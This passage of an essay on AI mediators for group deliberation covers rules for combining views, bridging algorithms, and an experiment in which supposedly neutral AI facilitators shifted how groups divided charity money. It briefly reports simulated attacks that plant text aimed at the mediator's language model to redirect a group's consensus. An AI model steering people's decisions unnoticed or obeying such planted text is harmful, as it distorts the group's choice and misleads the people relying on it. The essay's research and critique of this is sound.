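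These results call for caution because the same language model, Google's Gemma 4, ran the chatbot and scored the discussions. It may have given higher scores to a way of arguing that people had just picked up from the chatbot. The researchers made this less likely by comparing its scores with those of a second Google model and having people check 108 messages. The gains in empathy also did not fully last. After the discussion, the chatbot users still reported more empathy than those who had written alone, but not significantly more than those who had watched the video.

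The experiment is a useful test of the third position, because the chatbot didn't try to bring anyone's views closer together. Participants' positions changed by about the same amount in all three conditions, between 0.7 and 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. But during the discussion, the distance between the most extreme members of a group shrank by 0.56 points among chatbot users and 0.37 among those who had watched the video. The main analysis tests each drop separately, not the difference between them, so that difference could be due to chance. If it's real, people who prepare to understand one another may also agree more, even when no one aims for agreement. The quality score also isn't fully independent of agreement, since one of its seven parts rewards efforts to build consensus.

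### A chatbot that argues back

Other researchers think people need a real opponent, or a convincing imitation of one. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* describes CONSIDER, which Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026) built for disputes over issues like abortion and war that many people avoid discussing because they are so divisive. It draws on Mill's defence of hearing opposing views and is meant to help users clarify their own values.

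A user chooses a topic and narrows it to something concrete. One AI agent asks what they believe, why, and how strongly, then writes a summary for them to correct. A second agent uses the summary to write a profile of a realistic opponent, with values and commitments the opponent won't give up. Writing the profile in advance is meant to stop the opponent from drifting toward the user's views, as chatbots often do. A third agent argues with the user from that profile and tries to work out whether the two sides disagree about facts or about values. At the end, the user gets an analysis of where the two sides agreed and differed.

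CONSIDER talks to one person and writes nothing on behalf of a group, so it isn't an AI mediator, but its designers make a good argument about what mediators should aim for. Some researchers judge chatbots by whether they move people toward the middle of a scale. If someone's support for a position on immigration falls from 7 to 4 after a short chat, the same change in score could mean that they thought again, or just that they were tired or deferring to the machine.

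Nobody has yet tested whether CONSIDER clarifies anyone's values. Sixteen experts tried it in February 2026 and listed ways it could go wrong. Users might treat the conversation as a contest, become more entrenched, or come to prefer arguing with a machine to arguing with people. It also can't search for evidence, so it may let false claims stand. An opponent that a language model invents may not resemble the people who actually disagree with the user. A mediator working with a real group could avoid this last problem by using the members' own arguments.

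### DeepMind's broader idea of common ground

DeepMind's researchers have moved some way toward this position. In their 2026 follow-up, Tessler and colleagues present a group statement that records a disagreement as an agenda for later discussion, and cite Gutmann and Thompson's economy of disagreement in support. (They also use the word "meta-consensus", but for something else, which is accepting a result because the process was fair.)

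For the Bloomfield jury, such a statement might record that all twelve jurors care about the forest and the community, that they disagree about how much damage an open road would do, and that seven would close it. A council could learn much more from this than from a sentence about "balancing access with conservation", which all twelve might also sign.

Endorsement is still a poor test of such a statement, because people might endorse an account that makes their opponents look foolish. The mediator would need to check accuracy separately, for example by asking each side to approve the description of its own position before the whole group sees the text.

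### Does this avoid the decision?

The road has to be either open or closed, however well people understand one another. If a mediator stops once everyone understands the dispute, the road stays open by default, and those who wanted to close it may reasonably feel they have wasted four days.

*What Deliberative Democracy Means* argues that deliberation has to end in a decision that binds everyone for a time, unlike a talk show or an academic seminar. People can challenge the decision later, which makes it easier for the losers to accept. So the mediator prepares people for a vote but doesn't replace it.

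Meta-consensus can also make the vote work better. Suppose three jurors rank three of the options:

- The first prefers sealing the track, then leaving it alone, then closing it.
- The second prefers leaving it alone, then closing it, then sealing it.
- The third prefers closing it, then sealing it, then leaving it alone.

Two of the three jurors prefer sealing the track to leaving it alone, two prefer leaving it alone to closing it, and two prefer closing it to sealing it. No option beats both of the others, so whoever decides the order of the votes can decide the result. If all three came to see the question as how much access to allow, the third juror, whose first choice is closure, would rank leaving the track alone second, because it's closer to closure than sealing is. Leaving it alone would then beat both alternatives, though nobody's first choice would have changed.

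But the third juror's original ranking may be sensible. Someone could want either a protected forest or a proper road, and think an eroding track is worse than either. A mediator that pressed this juror to rank the options by access would be changing the juror's preferences to make the vote tidier.

The reply also works only if somebody has the authority to hold a vote. The tenant and the landlord arguing over a carpet have no such authority, and the landlord could keep the £300 even if they understood each other completely. The third position is therefore least convincing as a reason to withhold proposals from people who want them.

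### Whose idea of understanding?

A mediator that aims at understanding still has to decide which values and beliefs deserve a hearing. Dryzek and Niemeyer accept this and don't want meta-consensus to cover Nazi values or crackpot science. They also warn that campaigners against racial discrimination could weaken their cause by accepting racist values as legitimate. Some of their tests are debatable. For example, they would exclude climate claims that rest only on research by partisans, whether oil companies or environmentalists. A partisan source is a reasonable ground for suspicion, but it doesn't show that the research is wrong.

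Powerful people can also shape what a dispute seems to be about. When Australia debated becoming a republic, opponents of the proposed model called it a "politician's republic". Dryzek and Niemeyer suggest that this led voters to see a choice between elitist and non-elitist options. After a deliberative poll, participants saw it mainly as a choice between a republic and a monarchy. An AI mediator that writes the opening summary of a dispute has some of the same power to shape how people see it.

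In *Democratic Consensus as an Essential Byproduct* (2014), the philosopher Michael Fuerstein objects to aiming at meta-consensus at all. He compares consensus to falling asleep, which people manage only by not trying too hard. When a question has a right or best answer, people should try to form beliefs that the evidence and arguments support, and let agreement follow if it does. The same applies to agreement about which considerations count. If all five members of the voting-age group agreed that only turnout mattered, they would have a meta-consensus that left out fairness. A mediator following Fuerstein's advice would ask them what they had overlooked, even if the answer gave them more to disagree about.

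It is even harder to score people's understanding neutrally. CONSIDER's analysis rates the user's "epistemic humility", and someone who is certain that torture is always wrong could get a low score without having reasoned badly. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues acknowledge that their design reflects a liberal tradition of individual autonomy and open debate, which may not suit communities with different ideas about moral authority.

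So understanding isn't a neutral aim, but parties can check some of the mediator's work themselves. A Preservationist who rejects the mediator's whole idea of a good discussion can still tell whether the mediator has correctly described the case for closing the road.

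## How the rule for combining views decides which disagreements survive

Even a mediator that describes every member's position accurately must decide what to publish in the group's name. An instruction to "find common ground" doesn't determine the choice, because the text most members prefer, the one with the highest average approval and the one nobody much dislikes can all be different.

Suppose the five members of the voting-age group score four draft statements, from 1 for complete rejection to 9 for complete endorsement.

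| Statement | Three supporters | Two opponents | Total | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1: Lower the voting age to 16 now | 9, 9, 9 | 1, 1 | 29 | 1 |
| S2: Lower it to 16 once every school teaches how elections work | 7, 7, 7 | 5, 5 | 31 | 5 |
| S3: Young people need more influence, and schools should teach how elections work | 6, 6, 6 | 6, 6 | 30 | 6 |
| S4: Keep the voting age at 18 | 1, 1, 1 | 9, 9 | 21 | 1 |

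Four reasonable rules give four different results.

| Rule | Result | What an outsider learns | What an outsider can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked majority vote | S1 | What the larger side wants | That two of the five reject it |
| Highest total | S2 | That the group leans toward a conditional change | That two members are lukewarm and three would rather not wait |
| Best result for the least satisfied member | S3 | What everyone can accept | That the group is split over 16 at all |
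| Proportional slate of two | S1 and S4 | That there are two opposed camps | Which camp is larger, and that all five could accept S3 |

All four rules treat members alike, because the results depend only on the scores, not on who gave them. So a mediator's designer can't choose between the rules just by promising to be fair to everyone.

### Rankings, averages and the least satisfied member

The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which depends only on the order in which members rank the draft statements. Three of the five members put S1 first, so it beats every other statement by three votes to two, no matter how much its opponents dislike it.

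In DeepMind's trials, the finished statements were more balanced than S1, partly because of the members' critiques and probably also because of the range of drafts. Without S1 among the drafts, the same vote would have picked S2, and without either, S3. The choice of drafts can therefore matter as much as the voting rule. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 follow-up that the original system had no step to make its drafts represent the range of opinion and only removed exact duplicates. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, describe this as a new form of agenda control, in which control shifts from the organisers to the language model.

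An earlier DeepMind system used scores instead of rankings. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, trained a model to predict how strongly each member would agree with a draft. They then combined the predictions using a social welfare function, a formula from economics that turns individual scores into one score for the group:

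W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

The u's are the members' scores, n is the size of the group, and α sets how much extra weight low scores get. When α is 0, W is the plain average. This is the utilitarian rule, and it picks S2, with 6.2 against 6.0 for S3. As α rises toward infinity, W approaches the lowest score in the group. This is the worst-off rule, which follows the philosopher John Rawls's idea of judging an arrangement by how its least fortunate members fare, and it picks S3. (At α = 1 the formula is undefined, so the geometric mean replaces it.) In the example, S2 stays ahead until α reaches about 2.4. Someone has to decide how much average approval to give up for the sake of the least satisfied member, because there is no mathematically neutral choice of α.

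Bakker and colleagues tried several of these rules on real groups and found no reliable difference in either the average or the lowest level of agreement. Drafts that the system picked for their average appeal already did fairly well with the strongest dissenters. The choice of rule matters little if one model writes sixteen drafts that all resemble S2 and S3, and much more if the options differ as sharply as S1 and S4.

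Even an ordinary draft can leave out a disagreement. In one of the paper's examples, three people considered whether to lower speed limits. The first wanted lower limits only in places like built-up areas, the second wanted lower limits in general, and the third was mostly content. The utilitarian rule selected a statement that began "We believe that speed limits are currently appropriate" and then called for stricter enforcement and for teaching people how fast driving affects pollution and fuel use. It included some of the second person's reasons but not the request for lower limits.

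People also seem to notice when a statement leaves them out. The researchers wrote some statements without using one or two members' opinions and didn't tell anyone. The excluded members agreed with these statements about half a point less than the others did on a seven-point scale, but rated the writing about as highly.

DeepMind later switched to rankings, partly because adding up scores assumes that one person's 7 means the same as another's. Blair and Larson keep the scores but favor the worst-off rule, arguing that a consensus statement should be agreeable to all parties. Their system applies the rule as it writes. A language model stands in for each member, and the system builds the text a few words at a time, keeping the partial sentences that the least satisfied stand-in finds most natural. On three questions from DeepMind's data, the results suited the least satisfied stand-in much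 better than the Habermas Machine's statements did.

That comparison favours the new method, because the researchers scored the texts on the quantity their system was built to improve, and no people rated them. They also found only a fairly weak match between the stand-ins' judgements and people's ratings. They recommend treating the output as material for discussion until researchers understand the method better.

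### Publishing several statements

A mediator can publish more than one text. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) presents a system that condenses many written opinions into a short slate of statements, each representing an equal share of the participants. To choose two statements for the voting-age group, the system would first look for the one that some group of three members would all score as highly as possible, which is S1. It would then set those three aside and repeat the search for the remaining two, which gives S4.

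The system chooses k statements to represent n people, and it comes with a guarantee called balanced justified representation. If a group of at least n/k people would all give the same statement at least a certain score, the system must match at least one of them with a chosen statement that they score at least that highly. The guarantee assumes that the language model predicts preferences perfectly and always finds the best statement, so it holds only approximately with a real model.

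With five people and two statements, n/k is 2.5, so the guarantee covers only groups of three or more. The two opponents are too few to qualify, and a slate of S1 and S2 would also satisfy the guarantee. They get S4 only because of how the system searches. With three statements, the threshold falls to 1.67, so the two opponents qualify and S4 has to appear. A longer slate therefore guarantees representation to smaller minorities.

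Fish and colleagues tested the system on abortion, with 100 US residents who wrote about their views at length. Three of the resulting five statements were clearly pro-choice and one was pro-life. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but support for legal access in cases of special hardship. The researchers then showed the statements to 100 new people and matched twenty of them to each one, to make the ratings as high as possible. Of the 100, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented.

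This result probably owes more to having a slate of statements than to the guarantee. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to write five statements from the same answers, without the guarantee, 78 people gave those top two ratings. The guarantee may still help smaller groups. To check whether a slate had neglected anyone, the researchers looked for groups whose members would all have been better served by a statement from the other slate. The largest such group had five people for the researchers' own slate and nine for GPT-4o's, both well short of the twenty that would break the guarantee.

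A slate can also mislead, because listing S1 and S4 side by side makes a group divided three to two look evenly split. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025) proposes addressing this problem by allotting space to each opinion in proportion to its support. With only two statements of similar length, printing the number of supporters next to each would be simpler.

### Approval across camps

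Polis, the opinion-mapping tool also written Pol.is, doesn't write a joint text. Participants submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, explain how the software turns the votes into a map:

1. It puts the votes in a table, with a row for each person and a column for each statement. "Agree" counts as 1, "disagree" as −1 and "pass" as 0. Where someone hasn't voted on a statement, the software fills in the average of the other votes.
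2. It reduces the table to two dimensions, so that people who vote alike are close together on the map.
3. It divides the people into between two and five groups, choosing the number that separates them most cleanly.
4. It finds the statements that best distinguish each group from everyone else, and the ones that all groups tend to support.

In the last step, the software estimates the chance that a member of each group agrees with a statement, then multiplies these chances. The estimate for a group is (1 + number who agree) / (2 + number who voted). Suppose the voting-age group used Polis, with its supporters and opponents as two groups, and that a score above 5 meant "agree" and 5 meant "pass". S3 would get 4/5 × 3/4 = 0.60, S1 and S2 would each get 4/5 × 1/4 = 0.20, and S4 would get 1/5 × 3/4 = 0.15. Real conversations need many more people and statements.

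S3 wins, as it does under the worst-off rule, because one group's rejection lowers the whole product however large the other groups are. But Polis would also display S1 and S4 as the statements that divide the two groups, so a reader would see the common ground and the disagreement together. The Taiwanese government has used Polis this way on questions such as how to regulate Uber.

Connor (2026), in *Computing consensus*, quotes the leader of a Dutch civic association that gave up Polis after one trial because the statements it listed as consensus had no real connection with one another. Connor argues that Polis produces "illusions of consensus" because it looks for patterns in votes without taking into account what the statements mean or whether people have discussed them. Part of this objection is to the word "consensus". People in every group might approve of both "cut council tax" and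 "spend more on libraries" without having a plan that does both. Such a list is a useful starting point for discussion, but it's misleading to present it as the participants' collective position.

Bridging methods also favour content that people in different camps approve of. The best-known example is Community Notes on the social network X, where users write notes that correct or add context to misleading posts. According to X, the site displays a note if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it helpful. Meta has introduced a programme of the same name on Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

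X doesn't ask contributors about their politics. It infers their viewpoints by fitting a model to their past ratings, in which 1 means "helpful", 0.5 "somewhat helpful" and 0 "not helpful":

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, i_u is how generous a particular rater is, and f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. The product f_u × f_n is positive when the rater and note are on the same side and negative when they're on opposite sides. The note's appeal after the model accounts for viewpoint is i_n. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) reports that the basic model rates a note helpful if i_n is at least 0.40 and unhelpful if it is −0.08 or lower.

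The voting-age statements illustrate this. We rescale the scores so that 1 becomes 0 and 9 becomes 1, and put supporters at +1 on the viewpoint scale and opponents at −1. To keep the example simple, we set μ to 0.2 and each rater's generosity to 0, and ignore the real model's penalties on extreme values.

| Statement | Supporters' rating | Opponents' rating | Viewpoint (f_n) | Appeal across camps (i_n) | Result |
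|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | Below threshold |
| S2 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.425 | Published |
| S3 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0 | 0.425 | Published |
| S4 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.3 | Below threshold |

If another thousand people joined the supporters and rated S1 as the first three did, its i_n would still be 0.3, so a large majority can't get a note shown on its own. This protects minorities from being outvoted, but it also prevents S4 from being shown, so readers don't learn what the minority thinks.

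Bridging works only across the divides that the model can represent. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the basic model to about 213 million ratings and found that it needed a second scale. The first scale roughly matches left and right, and they interpret the second as trust in institutions. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and hardly divided people along the first scale, X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little division on the second, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most.

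Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful, and adding a second scale wouldn't by itself get them published under the present rule. But the current model can't record disagreement about a note between people who trust institutions and people who distrust them. X also publishes a smaller share of notes on some of the most contested topics. It published 6.7% of the notes on immigration and 6.3% of those on Israel and Gaza, compared with 27.2% of those on scams and fraud.

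### Vague statements and wrong predictions

S3 wins under the worst-off rule because it leaves out the question that divides the group, and the rule favors leaving out more as the group grows. Suppose each person independently has a 95% chance of finding a specific proposal acceptable. The chance that nobody objects is 77% in a group of five but only 0.6% in a group of 100, so a mediator trying to satisfy the least satisfied member of the larger group will almost always have to drop the proposal. A rule based on averages would keep it, because about 95% of people would still approve.

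Scoring people by camp instead of individually reduces the problem, since a single objector no longer has a veto, but it doesn't solve it, as the Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders found when they looked for answers with support in every group. *Habermolt*, a paper about a platform where AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users, compares ten ways of producing a joint statement. No method was best at both representing the participants and giving policymakers something they could act on. Language models did the judging and there were only ten deliberations, so the exact rankings don't mean much, but one would expect the two aims to conflict, given the arithmetic.

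Blair and Larson point out that a system choosing one word at a time tends to hedge, because a noncommittal word puts nobody off. A system that searches further ahead may find a qualification that makes a contentious proposal acceptable. For example, "lower the voting age to 16" might be rejected after the first few words, while "lower the voting age to 16 for local elections, and review the results after five years" might do well.

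A wrong prediction does more damage under some rules than others. Suppose a mediator misreads one supporter of votes at 16, perhaps because of unusual phrasing, and gives that person an opponent's scores. The ranked majority method then switches from S1 to its opposite, S4. The highest-total rule moves only from S2 to S3, and the worst-off rule still picks S3. In the Habermas Machine, members vote on the last four drafts themselves, which would correct the mistake if S1 were among them.

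Mistakes of this kind are common. The model that Fish and colleagues used put about 13% of pairs of ratings in the wrong order. Tessler and colleagues suggest that a system could track its uncertainty about each person's view and weigh several possible readings of it instead of relying on one.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found that language models also tend to under-represent minority positions when they summarize large consultations. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) notes that minority views are often scarce in the models' training data as well. If a summary omits S4, no rule applied afterward can restore it, however fair the rule is.

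### Exaggeration

The example assumes sincere scores, but people with something at stake may misreport theirs. Under the highest-total rule, one supporter could give S2 and S3 a score of 1 instead of 7 and 6. Both totals would fall to 25, and S1 would win with 29. Under the worst-off rule, the same person could lower their score for S3 to 4, which would make S2 the winner. In both cases, the supporter gets a statement they like better by misreporting, and two people who told the truth get one they like less.

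Rankings limit the damage because nobody can put a draft lower than last, however much they claim to hate it. Under the Schulze method, neither opponent can change the result in this example by misreporting. But in the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that any method of choosing one winner from three or more options sometimes rewards a false ranking, unless it rules out some options in advance or lets one person dictate the result.

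The Habermas Machine also predicts its first rankings from what people write, so a member can still gain by writing as if no compromise were acceptable. A cruder tactic is to write text aimed at the language model instead of the group. Gudiño-Rosero (2026) simulated such attacks in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, using data from a 2023 UK deliberation experiment. The attacks could amplify some views, suppress others or redirect the consensus, and their success depended on the balance of opinion in the group and the attacker's rhetoric.

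Coordinated raters can exploit bridging by pretending to disagree with one another in general and then uniting behind one note. Andreou and Sirivianos cite simulations in which small coordinated groups could manipulate which notes appeared. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) lists some of X's defences, which include detecting groups that rate together and waiting for more ratings before confirming a note's status. A council consulting 50 residents would have far less data for such defences.

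### Does publishing dissent beside the common statement answer the objection?

Many critics object that common statements hide the people who disagree. The obvious remedy is to publish the disagreement alongside the common statement: "All five members want schools to teach how elections work. Three would lower the voting age to 16 now, and two would keep it at 18." A council would learn more from this than from the result of any one of the four rules. The mediator also has less reason to make the common part sound more complete than it is.

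For a group of five, this removes most of the objection. Anyone who can't accept the common text can add a sentence, and with the numbers given, readers won't mistake a three-to-two split for unanimity or an even division. This works best if dissenters write that sentence themselves or at least approve it. Fish and colleagues propose a similar check for important decisions. Participants would vote on one another's statements alongside the slate, and would adopt the slate only if the vote revealed no large enough group that it had failed to represent.

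With 1,000 people, nobody would read every dissenting sentence, so the mediator needs a rule for choosing which ones to include. That rule will again leave some disagreements out. A slate of five dissents would guarantee a place only to groups of 200 or more, and a bridging method would favour the dissents that annoy the other side least. An organiser could reserve space for people whom the decision affects especially badly, such as wheelchair users in a consultation on access, but choosing those people is a political judgement that can't be reduced to a scoring formula.

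Readers may also ignore the dissent. Bakker and colleagues warned in 2022 that someone could present a consensus statement as unanimous, or use it to justify actions that the group never supported. A press release could do this by quoting only the sentence about schools. Stating the disagreement in the same sentence as the agreement makes selective quotation harder.

Publishing dissent also doesn't answer the people who object to the process itself. If two members change their minds because the mediator's drafts made their position look weak, they will have no dissent to publish. The record would be accurate, but the group would still have lost a disagreement that might have been worth keeping.

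In some disputes, as in the peacebuilding project, there are good reasons not to publish every disagreement. When a tenant and a landlord settle over a deposit, there are no outside readers to inform, and a paragraph on who was right about the carpet might restart the argument.

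## Whether mediators steer groups without anyone noticing

Publishing dissent can't reveal a mediator's influence on people whose minds it has already changed, and those people may not have noticed the influence themselves. Such influence is steering, a shift in a group's decision that comes from the mediator rather than the members' reasons, whether or not anyone intended it. The most direct evidence of steering comes from an experiment in which strangers gave away money with a language model in their chat.

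### Dividing $7,200 among nine charities

Parisi and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran two studies in November 2025 with 879 people in groups of three. Each group considered nine charities over three rounds, three per round. In every round, the members privately decided how they would split money among that round's charities, chatted by text for up to five minutes, and then privately decided again. Their final splits determined how the researchers divided a real $7,200.

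The first study, with 204 people, compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini as facilitators. All three had the same short instruction to help the group agree on exact percentages. The second study, with 675 people, used only Gemini. Each group had one round without a facilitator, one with a facilitator that summarised the discussion, and one with a "problem-spotting" facilitator that stepped in when it saw problems such as a member going quiet or the group agreeing too hastily.

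To measure consensus, the researchers compared how far apart the members were on each charity with how far apart all nine of their figures were:

α = 1 − (average squared gap between members on the same charity) / (average squared gap between any two of the nine figures)

score = 25 + 75α, with anything below zero counted as zero

Before the chat, the three members of one group wanted to give a women's charity 60%, 45% and 40%, an ocean charity 20%, 30% and 30%, and a rainforest charity 20%, 25% and 30%. The average squared gap is 111 between members' percentages for the same charity and 338 between any two of the nine percentages, so α is 0.67 and the score is 75. If all three had wanted the same split, they would have scored 100.

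In the second study, the average score before the chat was about 88. It rose by 7.1 points without a facilitator, 8.5 with the summariser and 7.1 with the problem-spotter, but the differences between these increases were not statistically significant. A facilitator had little room to help, because more than half of the groups without one reached a perfect or near-perfect score. Every group had a reason to agree, since the researchers had promised more influence over the money to groups with higher consensus. The result gives little evidence about groups that are deeply divided or have more than five minutes to talk.

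### Where the money went

Agreement was about the same with and without a facilitator, but groups divided the money differently. The Global Fund for Women's average share was 5.5 percentage points smaller with the problem-spotter than without a facilitator, and 3.8 points smaller with the summariser. In a three-way split, 5.5 points is about a sixth of an equal share. If every round controlled the same amount of money, the charity lost only about $65 in total, but a 5.5-point shift in a £10 million council budget would move £550,000.

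The consensus score doesn't measure a shift like this. A group scores 100 whether it unanimously gives the women's fund 45% or 39.5%. The group agreement index has the same limitation because it doesn't depend on which side has the majority. An unchanged agreement score is therefore no evidence that a mediator is neutral.

The instructions in the second study described both facilitators as neutral and prohibited them from introducing their own ideas. Parisi and colleagues think the facilitators shifted the money mainly by repeating members' proposals. An unusual figure that one person mentions in passing can seem more serious once the facilitator restates it, and people tend to adjust from a number they have just seen. The shifts were larger for charities where people's allocations varied more, which fits this explanation, but the researchers didn't test it directly.

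A chat from the first study shows how this could happen. One member wanted to give two animal charities 40% each and an orphans' charity 20%. Another preferred 50% for each animal charity and nothing for the orphans, but was willing to change. Gemini repeated both proposals, and the first member offered to move to 50% each. Gemini then asked the group to confirm that split, or to make a case for "a smaller symbolic percentage" for the orphans. Nobody made that case. The members were pleased with the result and might have reached it anyway, but Gemini's wording made any share for the orphans sound like a token gesture.

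In another group, GPT-5 mini offered three splits before anyone had stated a preference, and one member picked one of them. Later it swapped two of a member's figures by mistake. The member wanted 20% for a rainforest charity and 40% for aid to Sudan, but had given the figures in a different order. It proposed 21% for the rainforest and 45% for Sudan, when its own method should have given 14% and 52%. Time ran out before anyone corrected the error.

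The statistical evidence for steering is strong enough to take seriously, but other researchers need to repeat the experiment. Parisi and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory. There were 18 comparisons across nine charities and two facilitators, so about one would look significant by chance at the usual threshold. The result for the women's fund is much stronger (p < 0.001). But the researchers compared final splits without subtracting what people had wanted before the chat, so some of the gap could have already existed. The test would also overstate the evidence if it treated three people who had just agreed with one another as independent.

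Human facilitators also repeat some proposals and forget others, and the experiment didn't include any for comparison, so it doesn't show that AI steers groups more than a person would. But habits vary from one human facilitator to another, so their effects may partly cancel out over many meetings. A single model that thousands of groups use could push them all in the same direction.

### Feeling included

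Participants in the second study generally preferred having a facilitator. Many said it made the discussion more inclusive, a theme that came up 90 times among people who preferred the summariser and 106 times among those who preferred the problem-spotter. But members did not contribute more equally. The variance in how many messages each member sent averaged 2.2 without a facilitator, 2.4 with the summariser and 2.1 with the problem-spotter. (Message counts of four, four and seven have a variance of 2.) Groups with a facilitator also sent slightly fewer messages, 14 per round instead of 15.

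Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion". The warning is fair, but their summary overstates the finding. It gives inclusion as people's main reason for preferring the facilitators, but people mentioned recaps and good questions more often. After each round, participants also rated how heard they had felt, averaging 4.5 out of 5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with one. So those who liked the facilitators often praised their inclusiveness, but participants as a whole didn't feel more included. The paper also reports that people trusted the process more, though none of its listed survey questions is about trust. Counting messages is a rough measure of inclusion, because a quiet member may gain influence if the facilitator repeats their one proposal.

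In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 281 five-person groups to choose a host city for a sporting event, giving each member different facts. All five members contributed at least one new fact in 61% of groups with a GPT-4o facilitator, compared with 39% of groups without one. Yet people in both kinds of group gave similar ratings of how far they had been able to contribute and to influence the decision. The facilitator often called on people by name, which encouraged some to share more, though one complained of being singled out.

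People's satisfaction is an even poorer guide to whether a mediator steered them. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in a political chat an AI assistant that suggested ways to phrase messages. Their partner rated the conversation more highly, and people's policy positions didn't change. In the charity experiment, people also preferred the conversations with AI, but the allocation of money changed. People liked the AI's help in both cases, so their approval can't show whether it changed the outcome. They couldn't have judged this for themselves either, because no group sees what it would have decided without the mediator.

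### Why agreement rose in other trials

These results don't necessarily conflict with the Habermas Machine trials, in which people's positions did move closer together. The experiments gave people different tasks and compared them with different groups.

| Experiment | What people did | Comparison group | Effect on agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tessler and colleagues | Wrote political opinions in private and judged AI drafts | Read and rated others' opinions, without a conversation | Rose only with the AI mediator |
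| Parisi and colleagues | Chatted about how to divide money | Had the same chat without a facilitator | Rose about equally with and without AI |
| Córdova and colleagues | Chatted about which job candidate was best | Had the same chat without a facilitator | Unanimous votes more likely with AI |

The choice of comparison group probably matters a lot. In the charity experiment, five minutes of ordinary chat brought people closer together without any help. People in DeepMind's earlier comparison group couldn't reply to one another, so the Habermas Machine may work better than silent reading but no better than conversation.

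Money is also easier to compromise on than a political opinion. Someone who wants to give a charity 50% of the money can accept 45% without changing their mind, but someone who opposes letting 16-year-olds vote has to reconsider the question before the researchers can record a change of side.

The hiring experiment by Córdova and colleagues shows that an AI facilitator can increase agreement in a live chat. The odds of a unanimous vote were more than four times as high with a facilitator as without one. Each member's information pointed to a different candidate, so these groups had more to resolve than the charity groups. That could explain why the facilitator helped, but so could the fact that the task had a right answer. Nobody has tested the two explanations separately.

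### Trust in a mediator that takes no side

A mediator with no stake in the outcome can still affect it. The Habermas Machine could therefore influence a group, even though the judges in DeepMind's trials had some reason to see it as more impartial than the human mediators, who had opinions of their own.

In May 2025, *Science* published a letter by Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg about the trials. According to *Letter in Science (2025)*, a summary by the philosophy research group MINT Lab, they argue that people may trust the system because they misunderstand its design choices, such as the ranking method and the model's tuning. Pearce, in *What if everybody argued at the same time?*, quotes their point that different voting procedures "can generate very different collective choices from the same inputs". They add that changing the model's settings would change which statements it selects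 as most representative.

In the voting-age group, for example, the same scores produced a different winner under each of four reasonable rules. Someone who saw only one rule's winner could easily think the machine had found what the group believed.

Cohen and Kugelberg call for research on how such perceptions affect outcomes. Their worry is plausible, but the trials didn't test whether participants misunderstood the system or trusted it for that reason. Researchers could test this by showing half the groups which statement each rule would have picked, then asking every group how fair the result was. If the informed groups gave lower ratings, some of the trust must have depended on not knowing about the alternatives. In Communications of the ACM, Sætra suggests also testing whether people judge identical statements differently when they think an AI wrote them.

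DeepMind's researchers don't appear to have replied to the letter directly. Their follow-up essay, first presented at a symposium in April 2025, a month before the letter came out, deals with many of the same concerns. Tessler and colleagues argue there that an explicit voting rule is a "transparent lever", since people can see how it combines views and ask for a different one. They propose explaining the system to participants, letting them correct its predictions of their preferences and monitoring it for bias while it is in use. They also cite their earlier check for slanted drafts, though that check could have missed a slant that every group shared.

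This is a good answer for the voting rule but a less convincing one for the drafts, because knowing how votes are counted doesn't tell people which options the language model failed to write. The essay also discusses the opposite risk, that people will distrust an algorithm even when it does better than a person, and recommends explanations partly to build confidence. Telling participants that the system "uses a fair voting method" might make them more confident, but showing them what other fair methods would have chosen would help them decide whether that confidence was justified.

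### What an audit would need

A group can't see how its discussion would have turned out without the AI mediator, so an auditor would have to compare many groups, randomly assigned to discuss the same question with or without it. Alsobay and colleagues also included groups with a human facilitator and groups that saw only a short reminder to share what they knew. All members contributed a new fact in 47% and 44% of these groups, respectively, compared with 61% of groups with the AI, so the AI's result wasn't just the effect of having any facilitator or reminder. An audit for steering would need similar comparisons, a record of everyone's position before and after, and a separate result for each option, chosen in advance.

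Testing one model isn't enough. In the five-minute charity chats, Gemini wrote about 540 words per round with the basic prompt and GPT-5 mini about 580, each roughly five times as many as the three people combined. Haiku wrote about 230, and participants liked it least. If a company replaces the model behind its mediator, an audit of the old one may no longer apply.

An auditor should also swap parts of the prompt. The summariser's "neutral" instructions included a sample sentence with the phrase "everyone wants to help people over planet". This could have influenced some decisions, though it can't easily explain why the women's fund lost money, since that charity helps people. The auditor could change the phrase to "planet over people" for a randomly chosen half of the groups and see whether environmental charities gained. If they did, the difference would have to come from the mediator,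 because the members' own reasons would be similar on average in both halves. The auditor could also change the order in which the charities appear.

Surveys are still useful for finding out whether people felt pressured or ignored, but the auditor should check them against the transcripts. It would help to record not only who spoke but also whose proposals the mediator repeated, whose it left out and which ones the group adopted. People, or a model other than the mediator, should code the transcripts. Alsobay and colleagues used GPT-4o both to facilitate the discussions and to identify the facts in them, so it could have made related mistakes in both jobs.

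All this takes a lot of groups. A common rule of thumb for having an 80% chance of detecting a shift is:

groups needed in each condition ≈ 16 × (standard deviation / size of shift)²

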